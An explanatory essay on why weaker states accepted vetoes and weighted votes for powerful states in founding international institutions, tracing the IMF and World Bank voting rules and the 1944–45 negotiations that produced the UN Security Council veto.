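# Vetoes and weighted votes for powerful states in founding international institutions

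## What are vetoes and weighted votes, and why would weaker states accept them?

The treaty that creates an international organisation has to settle how its members will make decisions. About four in five organisations give every member an equal vote, but some of the most important do not. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave five states the right to block almost any decision of the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security. A year earlier, the founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank had made votes depend largely on money, so that the United States could outvote dozens of poorer members. Both arrangements still stand, and anyone designing a new institution that needs the strongest states to join has to decide whether to copy them. The latest candidate for such an institution is an agreement on transformative AI, meaning AI that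 changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

No state had to join the UN or the IMF, yet most of the states that joined were weak and signed treaties that put them at a permanent disadvantage.

### The voting rules

A veto is the right to block a decision that otherwise has enough votes. Under a unanimity rule every member must agree, so every member has a veto. NATO works this way. In March 2011 France, the United Kingdom and the United States began bombing Libyan government forces. Turkey, which was not part of the bombing coalition, wanted NATO to take control of the operation, while France wanted political control to stay outside the alliance. Turkey held up NATO's planning over the dispute, which it could do without any other member's support.

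Under majority rule, each member has one vote and the side with more votes wins. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's, and none of the 193 members can block a resolution alone. The threshold, or the share of votes needed to pass a decision, can be higher than half. For instance, the Assembly requires two-thirds to admit a new member.

With weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, usually by money contributed, economic size or population. In ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, the European Union has about 45 percent of the votes and the next-largest members about 10 percent each, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). (Forethought, a research group, calls the survey a rough note and says that much of it came from conversations with language models,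 so its details deserve a second look before anyone leans on them.)

A treaty can also give a veto to particular states by name. If fourteen of the fifteen members of the UN Security Council vote for sanctions and China votes against, the sanctions fail. They would pass if the only vote against came from Brazil, sitting as an elected member.

A state can also block decisions without a formal veto if it holds a blocking share, meaning enough of the votes to keep a proposal below the threshold for passing. Amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has a little over 16 percent, so it can block any amendment even though the treaty grants it no veto. A state can lose its blocking share if its voting weight shrinks, but it keeps a formal veto until the treaty is amended.

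In practice, many organisations seldom vote. Members talk until nobody objects, a habit that Lockwood Payton (2010) examines in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, using the World Trade Organization as an example. The formal voting rules still matter. Zamora (1980) points out in *Voting in International Economic Organizations* that a single dissenter can end the consensus and force a vote, and that members can work out beforehand who would win it. A member that would lose therefore has little reason to hold out.

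### The Security Council, the IMF and the World Bank

The Security Council is the only international body that can authorise war or order every UN member to impose sanctions on a country. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto any decision that is not procedural by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

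The IMF lends to countries that can't pay their foreign debts or finance their imports, usually with conditions about budgets, exchange rates or banks. It also advises its members on economic policy. Delegates of 44 countries drew it up at a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Each member has a quota, an assigned financial share in the Fund, which largely determines its votes. Every member also has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5 percent of the total. An Executive Board runs the Fund day to day. The largest members each have their own director on the board, and smaller members form groups that each elect a director to cast all the group's votes.

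The World Bank came out of the same conference. It lends for development, including roads, power stations, schools, and increasingly whole government programmes. It has several bodies, including the original one, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which lends mainly to middle-income countries, and the International Development Association, founded in 1960, which gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest. Each member's votes in the original bank depend on its share of the capital, again with a small number of basic votes added. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, and amendments to the treaty need 85 percent.

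### Equal states and unequal burdens

Vetoes and weighted votes bring two principles into conflict. One is sovereign equality, the idea that all states have the same legal standing whatever their size. The UN is based on this principle under Article 2 of its Charter. Its defenders often draw an analogy with democracy, arguing that countries should have equal votes just as the richest and poorest citizens do. For a long time the principle also meant that decisions had to be unanimous, because no sovereign state could be bound without its consent. When Lord Robert Cecil helped to draft the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, he declared that international decisions must "by the nature of things be unanimous".

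The rival principle is that those who carry the burden should decide. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe a recurring dispute in international organisations, in which rich states demand more power because they contribute more money. Such disputes also arise outside relations between states. To resolve them, O'Neill and Peleg recommend a voting method that a Jewish community in Moravia used in the seventeenth century. They regard it as the natural counterpart of a two-house legislature.

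The democratic analogy is a weak argument for either side. Zamora cites writers who used it against equal votes for states, arguing that if people are equal, a country of a billion should have more votes than a country of ten thousand. That would support weighting votes by population, but not by wealth or military strength. Zamora thinks there was never a philosophical reason for weighting by wealth or strength. Governments gradually accepted it as they concluded that international bodies would not function otherwise.

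The case for privilege is therefore practical, and it leaves open whether the result is fair. Legitimacy, as used here, is the belief that an institution has the right to decide, whether or not the institution deserves that belief. Members may accept an unfair body because they are used to it, and may not accept a well-designed one. Their belief matters because few international bodies can force a member to do anything. In Zamora's view, the way an organisation takes decisions directly affects whether its members observe them. Forethought reports a survey of people who work with international organisations, in which a deliberative style of diplomacy was associated with higher perceived legitimacy. The survey measured insiders' beliefs, so it can't settle whether the organisations deserved them.

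### Slow decisions or outvoted members

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain voting rules in terms of two costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach the voting threshold, and exploitation costs are what members lose when others outvote them. A higher threshold raises decision costs because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs because fewer states can be outvoted. In a body of ten equal members, a threshold of six lets the majority override four members, and a threshold of eight lets it override two. A threshold of ten means no member can be outvoted, but any one of them can block every decision.

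Requiring unanimity causes more deadlock as membership grows. If each member independently had a 5 percent chance of objecting to any given proposal strongly enough to block it, a body of fifteen would pass about 46 percent of its proposals under unanimity, and an assembly of 193 would pass about one in 20,000. If only five of the fifteen could block, the body would pass about 77 percent. Real objections come in clusters, so these figures shouldn't be taken literally, but they help explain why naming the veto-holders is attractive. It shields a few states completely from being outvoted, with much less deadlock than a veto for all. Members without a veto can still be outvoted and exploited.

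Posner and Sykes say that every major voting system is controversial and unsatisfactory in some way, mainly because nobody has found a workable rule that permits efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. They consider this intellectual problem more important than great-power selfishness or the weakness of international law. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes on each issue at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that a state can spend heavily on the few matters it cares about most. They concede that it may be too new or unusual for anyone to adopt soon. Their diagnosis seems right about the general difficulty, but it explains less convincingly why weaker states so regularly lose, since there is no reason to expect a purely intellectual failure to favour the strong.

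No outside power enforces an international vote, so a member that loses can ignore the result. In Maggi and Morelli's (2003) model of this problem, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, because states that have all agreed to a measure have little reason to defect from it. Majority voting suits groups whose members already want similar things.

### Which organisations choose which rule

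The broadest evidence comes from Blake and Payton's dataset of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, roughly 80 percent of those founded in the period. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, uses a slightly adjusted version and counts 122 organisations with majority voting, 94 with unanimity and 48 with weighted votes.

An organisation's function predicts its voting rule quite well. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, being a bank or a fund raises the probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points. Being a commodity organisation, which brings together producers or consumers of something like coffee or tin, raises it by 30 points. Being a security organisation instead raises the probability of unanimity, by 48 points. Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of founders grows. For an organisation with none of these features, the chance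 of unanimity is around one half with about five founders and around a quarter with fifteen. Above forty founders it is close to zero, and almost all such organisations use majority voting. How democratic the founding governments were made no detectable difference.

The participation of a major power also raises the probability of weighted voting, but only by eight percentage points, which is small compared with the figure for banks. Great powers apparently get weighted votes mostly where the organisation would be useless without their money.

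The Security Council fits this pattern awkwardly. It deals with security, which pushes towards unanimity, but it belongs to an organisation with 51 founding members, which makes unanimity impractical. Giving five states a veto requires unanimity among the states that mattered most while allowing majority voting among the rest. The dataset can't show how well that combination works, because it has no separate category for vetoes held by named states. It also records only one rule for each organisation, the one for ordinary business in its highest body at the founding. It shows which features occur together, but not what negotiators had in mind.

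### The participation constraint

The usual explanation for the pattern is that a state joins an institution only if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside. Economists call this the participation constraint. A state's outside option is what it can obtain by staying out or by leaving later, and strong states have good outside options.

Suppose an institution produces 100 units of benefit if one strong state and ten weak states all take part. Without it, the strong state has 40, because it can do much of the work alone or with one or two partners, and each weak state has 2. Those add up to 60, so cooperation creates another 40 for them to divide.

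Now suppose all eleven states have one vote each and a majority divides the 100. The ten weak states can award the strong state 30 and keep 7 each. But the strong state gets 40 by staying out, so it doesn't join, and the weak states are left with 2 each. If the strong state instead has a veto and uses it against any division that leaves it less than 40, the others can get up to 6 each. That is less than the 7 they would have voted themselves, but more than the 2 they get if the strong state stays out, so weak governments that resent the veto would still do well to vote for it.

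| Arrangement | Strong state | Each weak state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 40 | 2 | 60 |
| Equal votes, if the strong state joined (it doesn't) | 30 | 7 | 100 |
| Veto, strong state takes only its outside option | 40 | 6 | 100 |
| Veto, strong state takes all it can | 80 | 2 | 100 |

Weaker states can gain from accepting a veto even if it causes some deadlock. If the veto blocks enough useful decisions to cut the yield from 100 to 80, the strong state's 40 leaves 4 for each of the others, still twice what they would have alone. They stop gaining only when the yield falls to 60.

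Some real bargains have worked this way. When bauxite producers set up an association in the 1970s, Australia, the only developed country among the founders, wanted decisions to require unanimity, and the others agreed in order to have it as a member. The founders of the African Development Bank made the opposite choice, excluding rich countries from outside the region to escape their political influence. According to Zamora, the bank then had trouble raising private capital, and in 1973 it set up a separate fund in which the rich contributors as a group held half the votes and the bank's African members held the other half. He suggests that the contributors accepted this partly because the fund was of minor importance to them.

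A strong state may need a veto even though it can leave, because leaving often makes it worse off than if it had never joined. If it could leave and still get its 40, the majority would know not to push it below that. But a member contributes capital, changes its policies and lets its own alternatives weaken. If leaving would reduce the strong state's 40 by 15, the majority can push it down to 25 before it leaves. A state that foresees this will ask for protection at the founding, when it can still refuse to join and keep its 40.

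Weak states face the same danger, usually in a worse form. Daßler and colleagues use a small model to show this. One group, the core, controls decisions and can adopt a policy that shifts an amount *x* from the others to itself. The others gain θ from joining and lose *w* if they break away without a legal right to do so, so they will tolerate any *x* up to θ + *w*. The core takes that much, which leaves them *w* worse off than if they had never joined. In the example, a weak state gets 6 inside the institution and 2 outside, so θ is 4. If it would lose 3 by breaking away, the core can take 7 and leave it with minus 1, so a weak state that foresees this doesn't join.

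Two devices repair the problem. A veto stops the core from taking anything, and the weak state keeps its 6. A right to leave freely, written into the treaty, limits the core to 4, and the weak state can't fall below 2. In the model either is enough to bring weak states in. (The exception is an agreement that a member would profit from deserting while the others stay bound. There the core has to keep the weak content anyway, and needs to offer no formal protection.)

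Founding treaties fit the prediction reasonably well. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, report exit clauses in 41 percent of organisations with unanimity, 57 percent of those with majority voting and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. This is a correlation, and the working paper explicitly makes no claim that the voting rule causes the exit clause. The IMF has an exit clause. An adviser to the US State Department wrote of the larger members that the right of small nations to leave "acts as a brake upon any inclination they might have" to use their votes without restraint. This is good evidence that someone on the American side understood the mechanism, but it came from the party with the votes, and a country that urgently needs an IMF loan can hardly leave.

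### What the argument does not justify

The worked example supports giving the strong state only 40, but a veto lets it hold out for more. It can reject a division that gives it 45, or 70, and wait for a better one. The weak states are no worse off than they would be alone as long as its share is no more than 80. In the bargaining model of *Voting and vetoing* (1996), members without a veto earn nothing in any equilibrium, so veto-holders collect the entire gain from cooperation, as in the bottom row of the example's table. Actual weak states have more leverage than in the model, since they can refuse as a group at the founding, and without them the strong state loses its share of the gain too. Still, most of the moral argument about great-power privilege should be about the gap between 40 and 80. The claim that strong states would not have joined otherwise may explain why they got something,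 but it doesn't show that they needed a veto over every subject and without a time limit.

The argument also depends on the threat to stay out being real. In the example, the other ten states know that the strong state would have 40 outside the institution. In a negotiation, they have to rely on what it tells them and their own guesses. If it would have only 25 outside but convinces them that it would have 40, it gets an extra 15 by bluffing. If it would have 40 but the others believe it would have 25, they may offer 30, and it stays out, leaving all eleven states poorer.

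Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, works out a version of this for a superpower bargaining with other states that hold vetoes. He is writing about Security Council decisions in the 1990s, but the logic also applies to founding an institution. Because the superpower can act alone or with an ally, it wins agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though usually not on its ideal terms. When the others are unsure whether it would really go ahead without their agreement, it sometimes acts alone even though everyone, itself included, would have preferred a deal. At other times, their doubt leads to joint action that the superpower would never have started without authorisation.

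A deeper difficulty is that the example treats the figure of 2 for the weak states as fixed. Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that strong states can change it. States with what he calls "go-it-alone power" can profit from an arrangement they set up without the others, and those left out cannot then return to the old situation. Suppose the strong state founds a trading club with three of the ten, and the club diverts business from the other seven, who drop from 2 to 1. Offered membership on terms worth 1.5, they join voluntarily, even though they are worse off than before the club existed. Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Rosecrance, reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits him with a new insight into why states join such institutions but rejects his explanation for the institutions' growing number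 and strength.

The point about consent does not depend on Gruber's reading of either case. A signature shows that a government preferred membership to the alternative it faced at the time. Whether the privileges left weak states better off depends on what would have happened if the strong states had not gone ahead, and we can't learn that from a list of signatories.

### Why the strong accept limits too

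Strong states often settle for less than they could extract from weaker ones. G. John Ikenberry, a scholar of international order, is the best-known proponent of one explanation. Daßler and colleagues count him among the writers who think powerful states use institutions to bind themselves, committing to respect the rights the rules give weaker states and not to use their power outside those rules. In the example, the ten weaker states have no reason to join if they expect to end up with 2 each. If the strong state can credibly commit to taking 60, each of them gets 4, and the strong state is still 20 better off than it would be alone. A promise of restraint from a state that can veto any change to the rules is less credible than one that others can enforce.

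Another reason is information. In *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson argues that powerful states take coercive plans to the Security Council, even when they could carry them out anyway, because its members have varied interests. Its decision therefore tells foreign governments and their publics something about the coercer's intentions that the coercer's own assurances cannot. Approval then brings support that would otherwise not come, but only if the body is able to refuse.

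American planners after the Second World War did not always want extra votes. *Designing The Multilateral Trading System* (2016) uses archival records to show that they at first preferred formally equal votes in the International Trade Organization, a planned companion to the IMF that was never created, because they thought equality suited its purposes better. They proposed a weighted scheme modelled on the IMF's only when the negotiations began to go against them, especially over the rules on balance-of-payments problems.

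Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation of the 1960s, shows how precisely a strong state can choose how much control to give up. According to Forethought, the United States could have built the system by itself but traded some control for the standing of an international venture. Under the interim agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required at least some European support. If sixty days passed without a decision, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent, which the United States could reach without any European votes.

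## How did five states come to hold a veto in 1945?

The Security Council veto came out of about eighteen months of negotiation, mostly among the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. All three wanted to be able to stop the new organisation from using force against their wishes. They argued about whether a great power should also be able to vote on a dispute in which it was involved, and whether it should be able to stop the Council from discussing one. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, argues that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope could all have been different.

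### From the American plan to Dumbarton Oaks

President Franklin Roosevelt thought the League of Nations had failed because it spread power and responsibility too thinly among its members, each of which could block a decision. According to *The Creation of the United Nations Organization* (Dolff, 2010), his remedy was to concentrate power in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China, which nobody could resist if they acted together.

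On 29 December 1943 Secretary of State Cordell Hull sent President Roosevelt a plan with several voting rules for the Council. A simple majority would settle procedural questions, and two-thirds would settle most others. For disputes and for the use or threat of force, the drafters left two options open: a three-fourths majority, or a rule that all four permanent members had to agree. Under either option, a state that was party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council voted on it.

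The abstention rule followed an old legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. If the United Kingdom had quarrelled with Egypt over the Suez Canal, it could not have voted, and the other members could have acted against it. Under the unanimity option, any other permanent member could still have blocked that action, so the rule was much less dangerous to a state with friends among the permanent members.

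The Soviet Union had no allies among the other three powers. The British and Chinese governments reportedly favoured a veto with compulsory abstention, as the Americans did, but the Soviet Union rejected abstention altogether. James points out that the Americans and British could accept the rule because they expected to have allies and influence on the Council. Stalin also remembered that the League had expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. Dolff describes the Soviet government as wanting two kinds of insurance against being outnumbered: a seat in the General Assembly for each of its sixteen constituent republics, and an absolute veto over everything the organisation did.

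Diplomats met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from August to October 1944 to draft the Charter. They held two rounds of talks because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not negotiate alongside Japan's enemy China. Staff from the American, British and Soviet delegations drafted a compromise on abstention, but the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it on 13 September. The governments published proposals for most of the UN's structure, with a note that the Council's voting procedure was still under consideration. Roosevelt then offered Stalin a narrower abstention rule. Stalin refused it in a letter of 27 December, arguing that it could set some great powers against others.

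By then the Americans had doubts too. A State Department memorandum of 8 January 1945 records Roosevelt worrying about what would happen if a quarrel between the United States and Mexico came before the Council and the United States had no vote.

James argues that the political leaders of all four powers quarrelled over abstention but supported a veto in nearly all other cases. He rejects the common account in which Stalin forced the veto on reluctant Western governments. Hull's plan is useful evidence because it was written for the president and not for Moscow, but it supports the argument only partly, since the veto was one of two options. American politicians also had a domestic reason to want a veto, as they doubted that the Senate would accept a treaty under which other states could send American troops to war. The journalist James Reston wrote in 1946 that the Soviet government and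 the American Senate had both opposed weakening the veto, and that no group of nations could withstand such a coalition.

### The Yalta formula

Roosevelt, Stalin and Winston Churchill met at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945. On the 6th Edward Stettinius, who had succeeded Hull, presented Roosevelt's compromise proposal. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* for the year shows that the British had already accepted it by 17 January.

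Under the compromise, a party to a dispute had to abstain when the Council was trying to settle it peacefully, for instance by recommending terms. When the Council was considering sanctions or force, every permanent member could vote, even one that had started a war. The text, preserved in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945), required seven of the Council's eleven votes for any decision. Stettinius listed other decisions that would need the agreement of all the permanent members, including recommendations on admitting, suspending or expelling a member and on choosing the Secretary-General.

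Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted the next day. He gave up little, because the Council can only make recommendations on peaceful settlement, and a great power can ignore them. The Soviet Union kept its full veto over decisions on sanctions, which bind every member of the UN.

The Soviet side had also lowered its demand for extra Assembly seats from sixteen to three, and the Americans and British agreed to support seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus). Roosevelt worried about how this would look at home. He privately asked Churchill and Stalin whether the United States could have two more votes if he needed them. Both agreed, but he never claimed them.

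### Article 27, clause by clause

Article 27 of the Charter keeps the Yalta formula almost word for word. Its first paragraph gives each Council member one vote. The second requires the votes of any seven members for procedural decisions, and the third requires seven votes, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members", for decisions on "all other matters".

The third paragraph ends with an exception that requires parties to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which deals with peaceful settlement, and under a clause on settling local disputes through regional organisations. They need not abstain under Chapter VII, which deals with sanctions and force. When the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen in 1965, the number of votes needed rose from seven to nine, but the rest of the article stayed the same.

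Article 27 of the UN Charter does not use the word "veto". The veto right comes from its requirement for the "concurring" votes of the permanent members. Read literally, that would let a permanent member block a decision by abstaining or staying away, and James notes that one commentator in 1945 considered the point open. In practice, the Council treats only a vote against as a veto, which allowed it to pass resolutions on the Korean War in June and July 1950 while the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

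Roosevelt's worry about Mexico can serve as an example. Suppose the United States and Mexico have a border dispute, and the Council votes on whether to recommend arbitration. The United States must abstain, but the Soviet Union can veto the recommendation even though it is not a party to the dispute. If the United States then sends troops into Mexico and the Council votes on sanctions, Chapter VII applies, so the United States can vote and veto them.

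The reach of the veto depends on which decisions count as procedural. The Charter puts five articles under the heading "Procedure", covering the Council's meetings, its subsidiary bodies, its rules and president, and the participation of states that don't sit on it. That leaves many doubtful cases. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a digest of the Council's practice, has entries on whether to invite someone to speak, postpone a debate, set up a body to establish facts, or keep a question on the Council's list. The most important case in 1945 was whether the Council needed the permanent members' consent to discuss a dispute at all, and the governments that had agreed on the voting formula turned out to disagree about this.

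### A veto on force and a veto on talk

Delegates from about fifty states met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 to finish drafting the UN Charter. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China sponsored the conference and had agreed to defend the text they brought. Each delegation had one vote, and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority of those voting, so the sponsors could not pass the Charter alone.

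Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, became the best-known critic of the veto. He arrived with 38 Australian amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks proposals and courted the journalists whom the larger delegations avoided. He didn't ask for the veto to be abolished. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* describes him as a tireless campaigner who accepted from the start that nobody could make a great power fight against its will. He told reporters that the large states could have a veto over shooting because they would "carry the burden" of it, but that he objected to "a veto on a talking match".

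Evatt based his argument on what each kind of decision required from the great powers. Enforcement would need their troops, and their chiefs of staff were to sit on a committee directing the UN's forces, which could hardly run a war in which its members were on opposite sides. Investigation and mediation needed no troops, so Evatt saw no reason why one great power should be able to block an attempt to settle a dispute, especially one far from its own region. His main amendment removed the veto from every part of peaceful settlement. At various times he also suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, or referring a blocked question to a regional organisation.

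The sponsors replied that settlement could not be cleanly separated from enforcement. They argued that an investigation or a recommendation might begin a chain of events that ended with the Council having to use force, and the permanent members would then bear the burden. This argument has some merit, since a Council that has publicly recommended terms will find it embarrassing to do nothing when one side rejects them. But Evatt's amendment let each permanent member keep its veto over the use of force, so a member could have accepted the embarrassment and still avoided having to fight.

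### The 23 questions

General debate on the veto began on 17 May in Committee III/1, which handled the Council's structure and procedures. Forde and Evatt (1945), in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, told their acting prime minister that New Zealand's delegate had called the Yalta formula far from clear and asked the sponsors to explain exactly which decisions a permanent member could veto. Only the British accepted. Their delegate Alexander Cadogan, speaking for himself, said that a permanent member could not block an inquiry into a dispute.

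On 22 May the smaller states put 23 written questions to the sponsors. By then the great powers' private talks had begun to overshadow the committee's meetings. *Voting Procedure*, a newspaper report of the same day based on a *New York Times* dispatch, described the small nations as having the will and the votes to deny the great powers a veto over peaceful settlement. This was a journalist's count, made three weeks before the vote, but it helps to explain why the sponsors spent so long on their answer.

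The sponsoring powers and France couldn't agree on how to read the Yalta voting formula. On 1 June the Soviet ambassador told the others that Moscow understood it to allow a veto even on discussing a dispute. Stettinius told them that the United States could not sign a Charter on that reading, according to a later cable from Forde and Evatt. In one of his telegrams to Moscow, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union* (U.S. State Department, 1945), he cited his own statement at Yalta, which stressed that every country should be able to get a full discussion and a fair hearing. The Soviet delegation had accepted the formula the day after hearing that statement.

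Harry Hopkins, who had been one of Roosevelt's closest aides, was already in Moscow. President Harry Truman, in office since Roosevelt's death in April, had sent him there to talk to Stalin about the government of Poland. Stalin trusted Hopkins, who raised the veto with him on 6 June. Stalin broke in to ask Molotov in Russian what the problem was, as if he had never heard of it. After Molotov explained, Stalin called it "an insignificant matter" and said they should accept the American position.

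Gromyko told the other delegations in San Francisco of Stalin's decision the next afternoon. Stettinius later wrote that there would have been no UN if Stalin had backed Molotov. James suggests that Stalin was willing to be generous because he had got what he wanted in Poland, where no free elections followed, but no document records that motive. A simpler explanation is that Stalin gave up very little by allowing free discussion, since the Soviet Union could still veto nearly any decision that came out of it.

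### The double veto

With the disagreement settled, the four sponsors agreed on a joint statement on 7 June and gave it to the conference the next day. France endorsed it. The statement confirmed that no single member could stop the Council from considering a dispute, but defended the Yalta formula as it stood on almost every other point.

Question 19 had asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural. The sponsors answered that the Charter already made the classification clear in most cases. If the Council had to vote on it, a permanent member could veto the decision to call the matter procedural and then veto the matter itself, a power known as the "double veto". James suggests that the smaller states might have been wiser not to ask without already knowing the answer.

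The Soviet Union used this method in May 1948, when the Council was considering the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. A majority wanted a subcommittee to hear evidence, and the Charter lists the creation of subsidiary bodies under "Procedure". The Soviet delegate voted against treating the proposal as procedural. The Council's president ruled that this vote made the proposal substantive, and the Soviet delegate then vetoed the subcommittee.

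The double veto doesn't always work, because the Council's president can rule that a question is procedural. In September 1950 the Nationalist government, which then held China's seat, tried to block an invitation to the communist government in Beijing. The president ruled that the invitation was procedural, and the ruling stood. According to James, the Council has not had to vote since 1959 on whether a question is procedural. The double veto has therefore been less important in practice than the critics of 1945 had reason to fear.

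| Position | Discussing a dispute | Peaceful settlement | Sanctions and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet demand, 1944 | Veto | Veto, even for a party to the dispute | Veto |
| Soviet reading of the Yalta formula, 1 June 1945 | Veto | Veto, but a party must abstain | Veto |
| Sponsors' statement, 7 June 1945 | No veto | Veto, but a party must abstain | Veto |
| Evatt's amendment | No veto | No veto | Veto |

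### France changes sides

The smaller states had hoped for help from France. In the summer of 1944, as Dolff notes, the other great powers had accepted it in principle as a future permanent member, but Charles de Gaulle's government had not been at Dumbarton Oaks or Yalta and resented its exclusion.

In February 1945 the sponsors gave France three days to decide whether to join them in issuing the invitations to San Francisco. France agreed on condition that it could propose amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks text. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* traces two weeks of telegrams in which the British drafted successive wordings to satisfy the French, until the Soviet government refused to change the invitation. The sponsors sent it out on 5 March without France. France was therefore free to criticise the text at the conference. Before the conference opened, it had also signalled that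 it would not take up its permanent seat, which would have left four states with a veto.

Stettinius pressed the French to reconsider, and they did. A permanent seat appealed to a government that wanted recognition as a great power after the humiliation of the war. It also protected the French empire. One French diplomat advised Paris that the veto might sometimes be a grave annoyance, but that it could also prevent the Council from "meddling unduly in affairs which are our own". During the conference, French troops entered Syria and Lebanon without the consent of either government. The United Kingdom wanted France on the Council as a counterweight to the Soviet Union on the European continent and as a second colonial power.

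France was soon bargaining in the great powers' private meetings. On 6 June its delegates were trying to protect its treaty with the Soviet Union, which was directed against any renewed German aggression. They wanted the parties to such treaties to decide when the Security Council could take over containing Germany. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixteenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments* (1945), Stettinius points out that France was already protected, because the Council could not take over unless France asked it to, and even then France could veto the decision.

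The historian Stephen Schlesinger, whom James quotes, attributes the gradual collapse of the campaign against the veto to France's change of mind. This probably gives France too much weight, because the 23 questions and the newspaper report that the small nations had the votes came after France had moved towards the sponsors. Still, France's defection left the critics without a great power on their side and gave the veto one more defender in the committee.

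China's seat also owed much to outside support. The United States backed China as a counterweight in Asia. Roosevelt for a while considered Brazil as a sixth permanent member, while Stalin would have preferred just two. James thinks only the American, British and Soviet vetoes were indispensable to founding the organisation.

### The votes in June

The sponsors told the conference that there would be no UN without the veto. Tom Connally, a Democratic senator from Texas in the American delegation, was the bluntest. By his own account, he told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto. "But you can also say, 'We tore up the charter!'" He then ripped up a copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table. On another occasion he said that the United States could make an alliance with the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union "and be done with it". Whether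 the great powers would really have chosen this alternative to the UN remains in dispute.

The committee voted on Evatt's amendment around one in the morning on 13 June. It lost by 10 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Minutes later, Evatt sent a cable calling the result "remarkable evidence of general approval" for the Australian view (Evatt 1945, *Evatt to Chifley*). His reason was that New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba had voted with Australia, while Belgium, Canada, India and others had abstained after declaring that they broadly agreed with it. If all fifteen abstainers had supported the amendment, it would have had a majority of 25 to 20, but not two-thirds.

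The committee then approved the voting article itself by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions; Colombia and Cuba voted against. James dates the vote to 20 June but cites the minutes of the committee's nineteenth meeting. The conference's general index (United Nations, 1955) puts the seventeenth meeting on 11 June and the twentieth on 13 June, so the vote can't have been later than 13 June. The committee's parent body, Commission III, met on 20 June, which may explain the confusion.

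Despite the wide margin in the second vote, the fifteen abstainers could have defeated the article. If they had all joined Colombia and Cuba in voting no, it would have had 30 votes out of 47, or 64 percent, and would have failed. That would have left the Security Council without a voting rule and tested whether the sponsors meant their threat. Most of the abstaining governments disliked the veto but wanted a UN. Abstaining let them register their dislike without risking the UN for an uncertain chance of changing the veto.

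Charles Webster, a historian in the British delegation, later suggested that the critics' attacks on the veto from so many directions had backfired, leading the great powers to assert it more strongly. The double veto gives his view some support. But if the smaller states had kept quiet, nobody would have learned before the signing that the Soviet Union claimed the right to veto discussion.

### What the smaller states received

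The smaller states' clearest gain on the veto itself was the right of discussion. A permanent member could prevent the Council from acting, but could not stop it from hearing a complaint against that member in public.

They did better with the General Assembly. The great powers had planned to confine it to general principles. Evatt's first proposals would have made the Council answerable to the Assembly. He soon dropped them and asked instead for the Assembly to have two rights: to discuss anything "affecting international relations", and to take over a dispute if three-quarters of its members believed the Council had stopped dealing with it. The great powers refused both.

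Evatt kept pressing for a broad right of discussion in the General Assembly. Stettinius offered free discussion of peace and security questions only. Evatt responded with wording that let the Assembly discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter. Because the Charter covers economic and social questions as well as security, this gave him nearly everything he had asked for. Dee calls the solution inspired. Moscow did not accept this wording until 20 June, six days before the Charter was signed. Article 10 now lets the Assembly discuss any such matter and make non-binding recommendations on it, but Article 12 bars recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it.

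The smaller states would also fill the six elected seats on the eleven-member Council. The Dumbarton Oaks plan already included these seats, so they were not a concession won in San Francisco. The five permanent members needed the votes of at least two elected members to pass anything, and any five elected members could block a decision by voting together.

Latin American states, supported by Australia, also objected strongly that the veto would let a distant great power stop neighbours from defending each other, because regional organisations would need the Council's permission to use force. Article 51, which the British delegation drafted, preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence until the Council has taken the necessary measures, so states can help a victim of attack without waiting for the Council's permission.

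The last concession was a conference to review the Charter. Evatt thought that the great powers had to lead the UN out of the war, but only for a transitional phase. He wanted a review in the fifth year, and he wanted later amendments to need the approval of only three of the five permanent members. The great powers would not give up their vetoes over amendments. To avoid losing a vote on the date, the Americans looked for what Connally called a "harmless compromise". The Assembly would be able to call a conference more easily, and the question would automatically come up at its tenth annual session if no conference had met by then.

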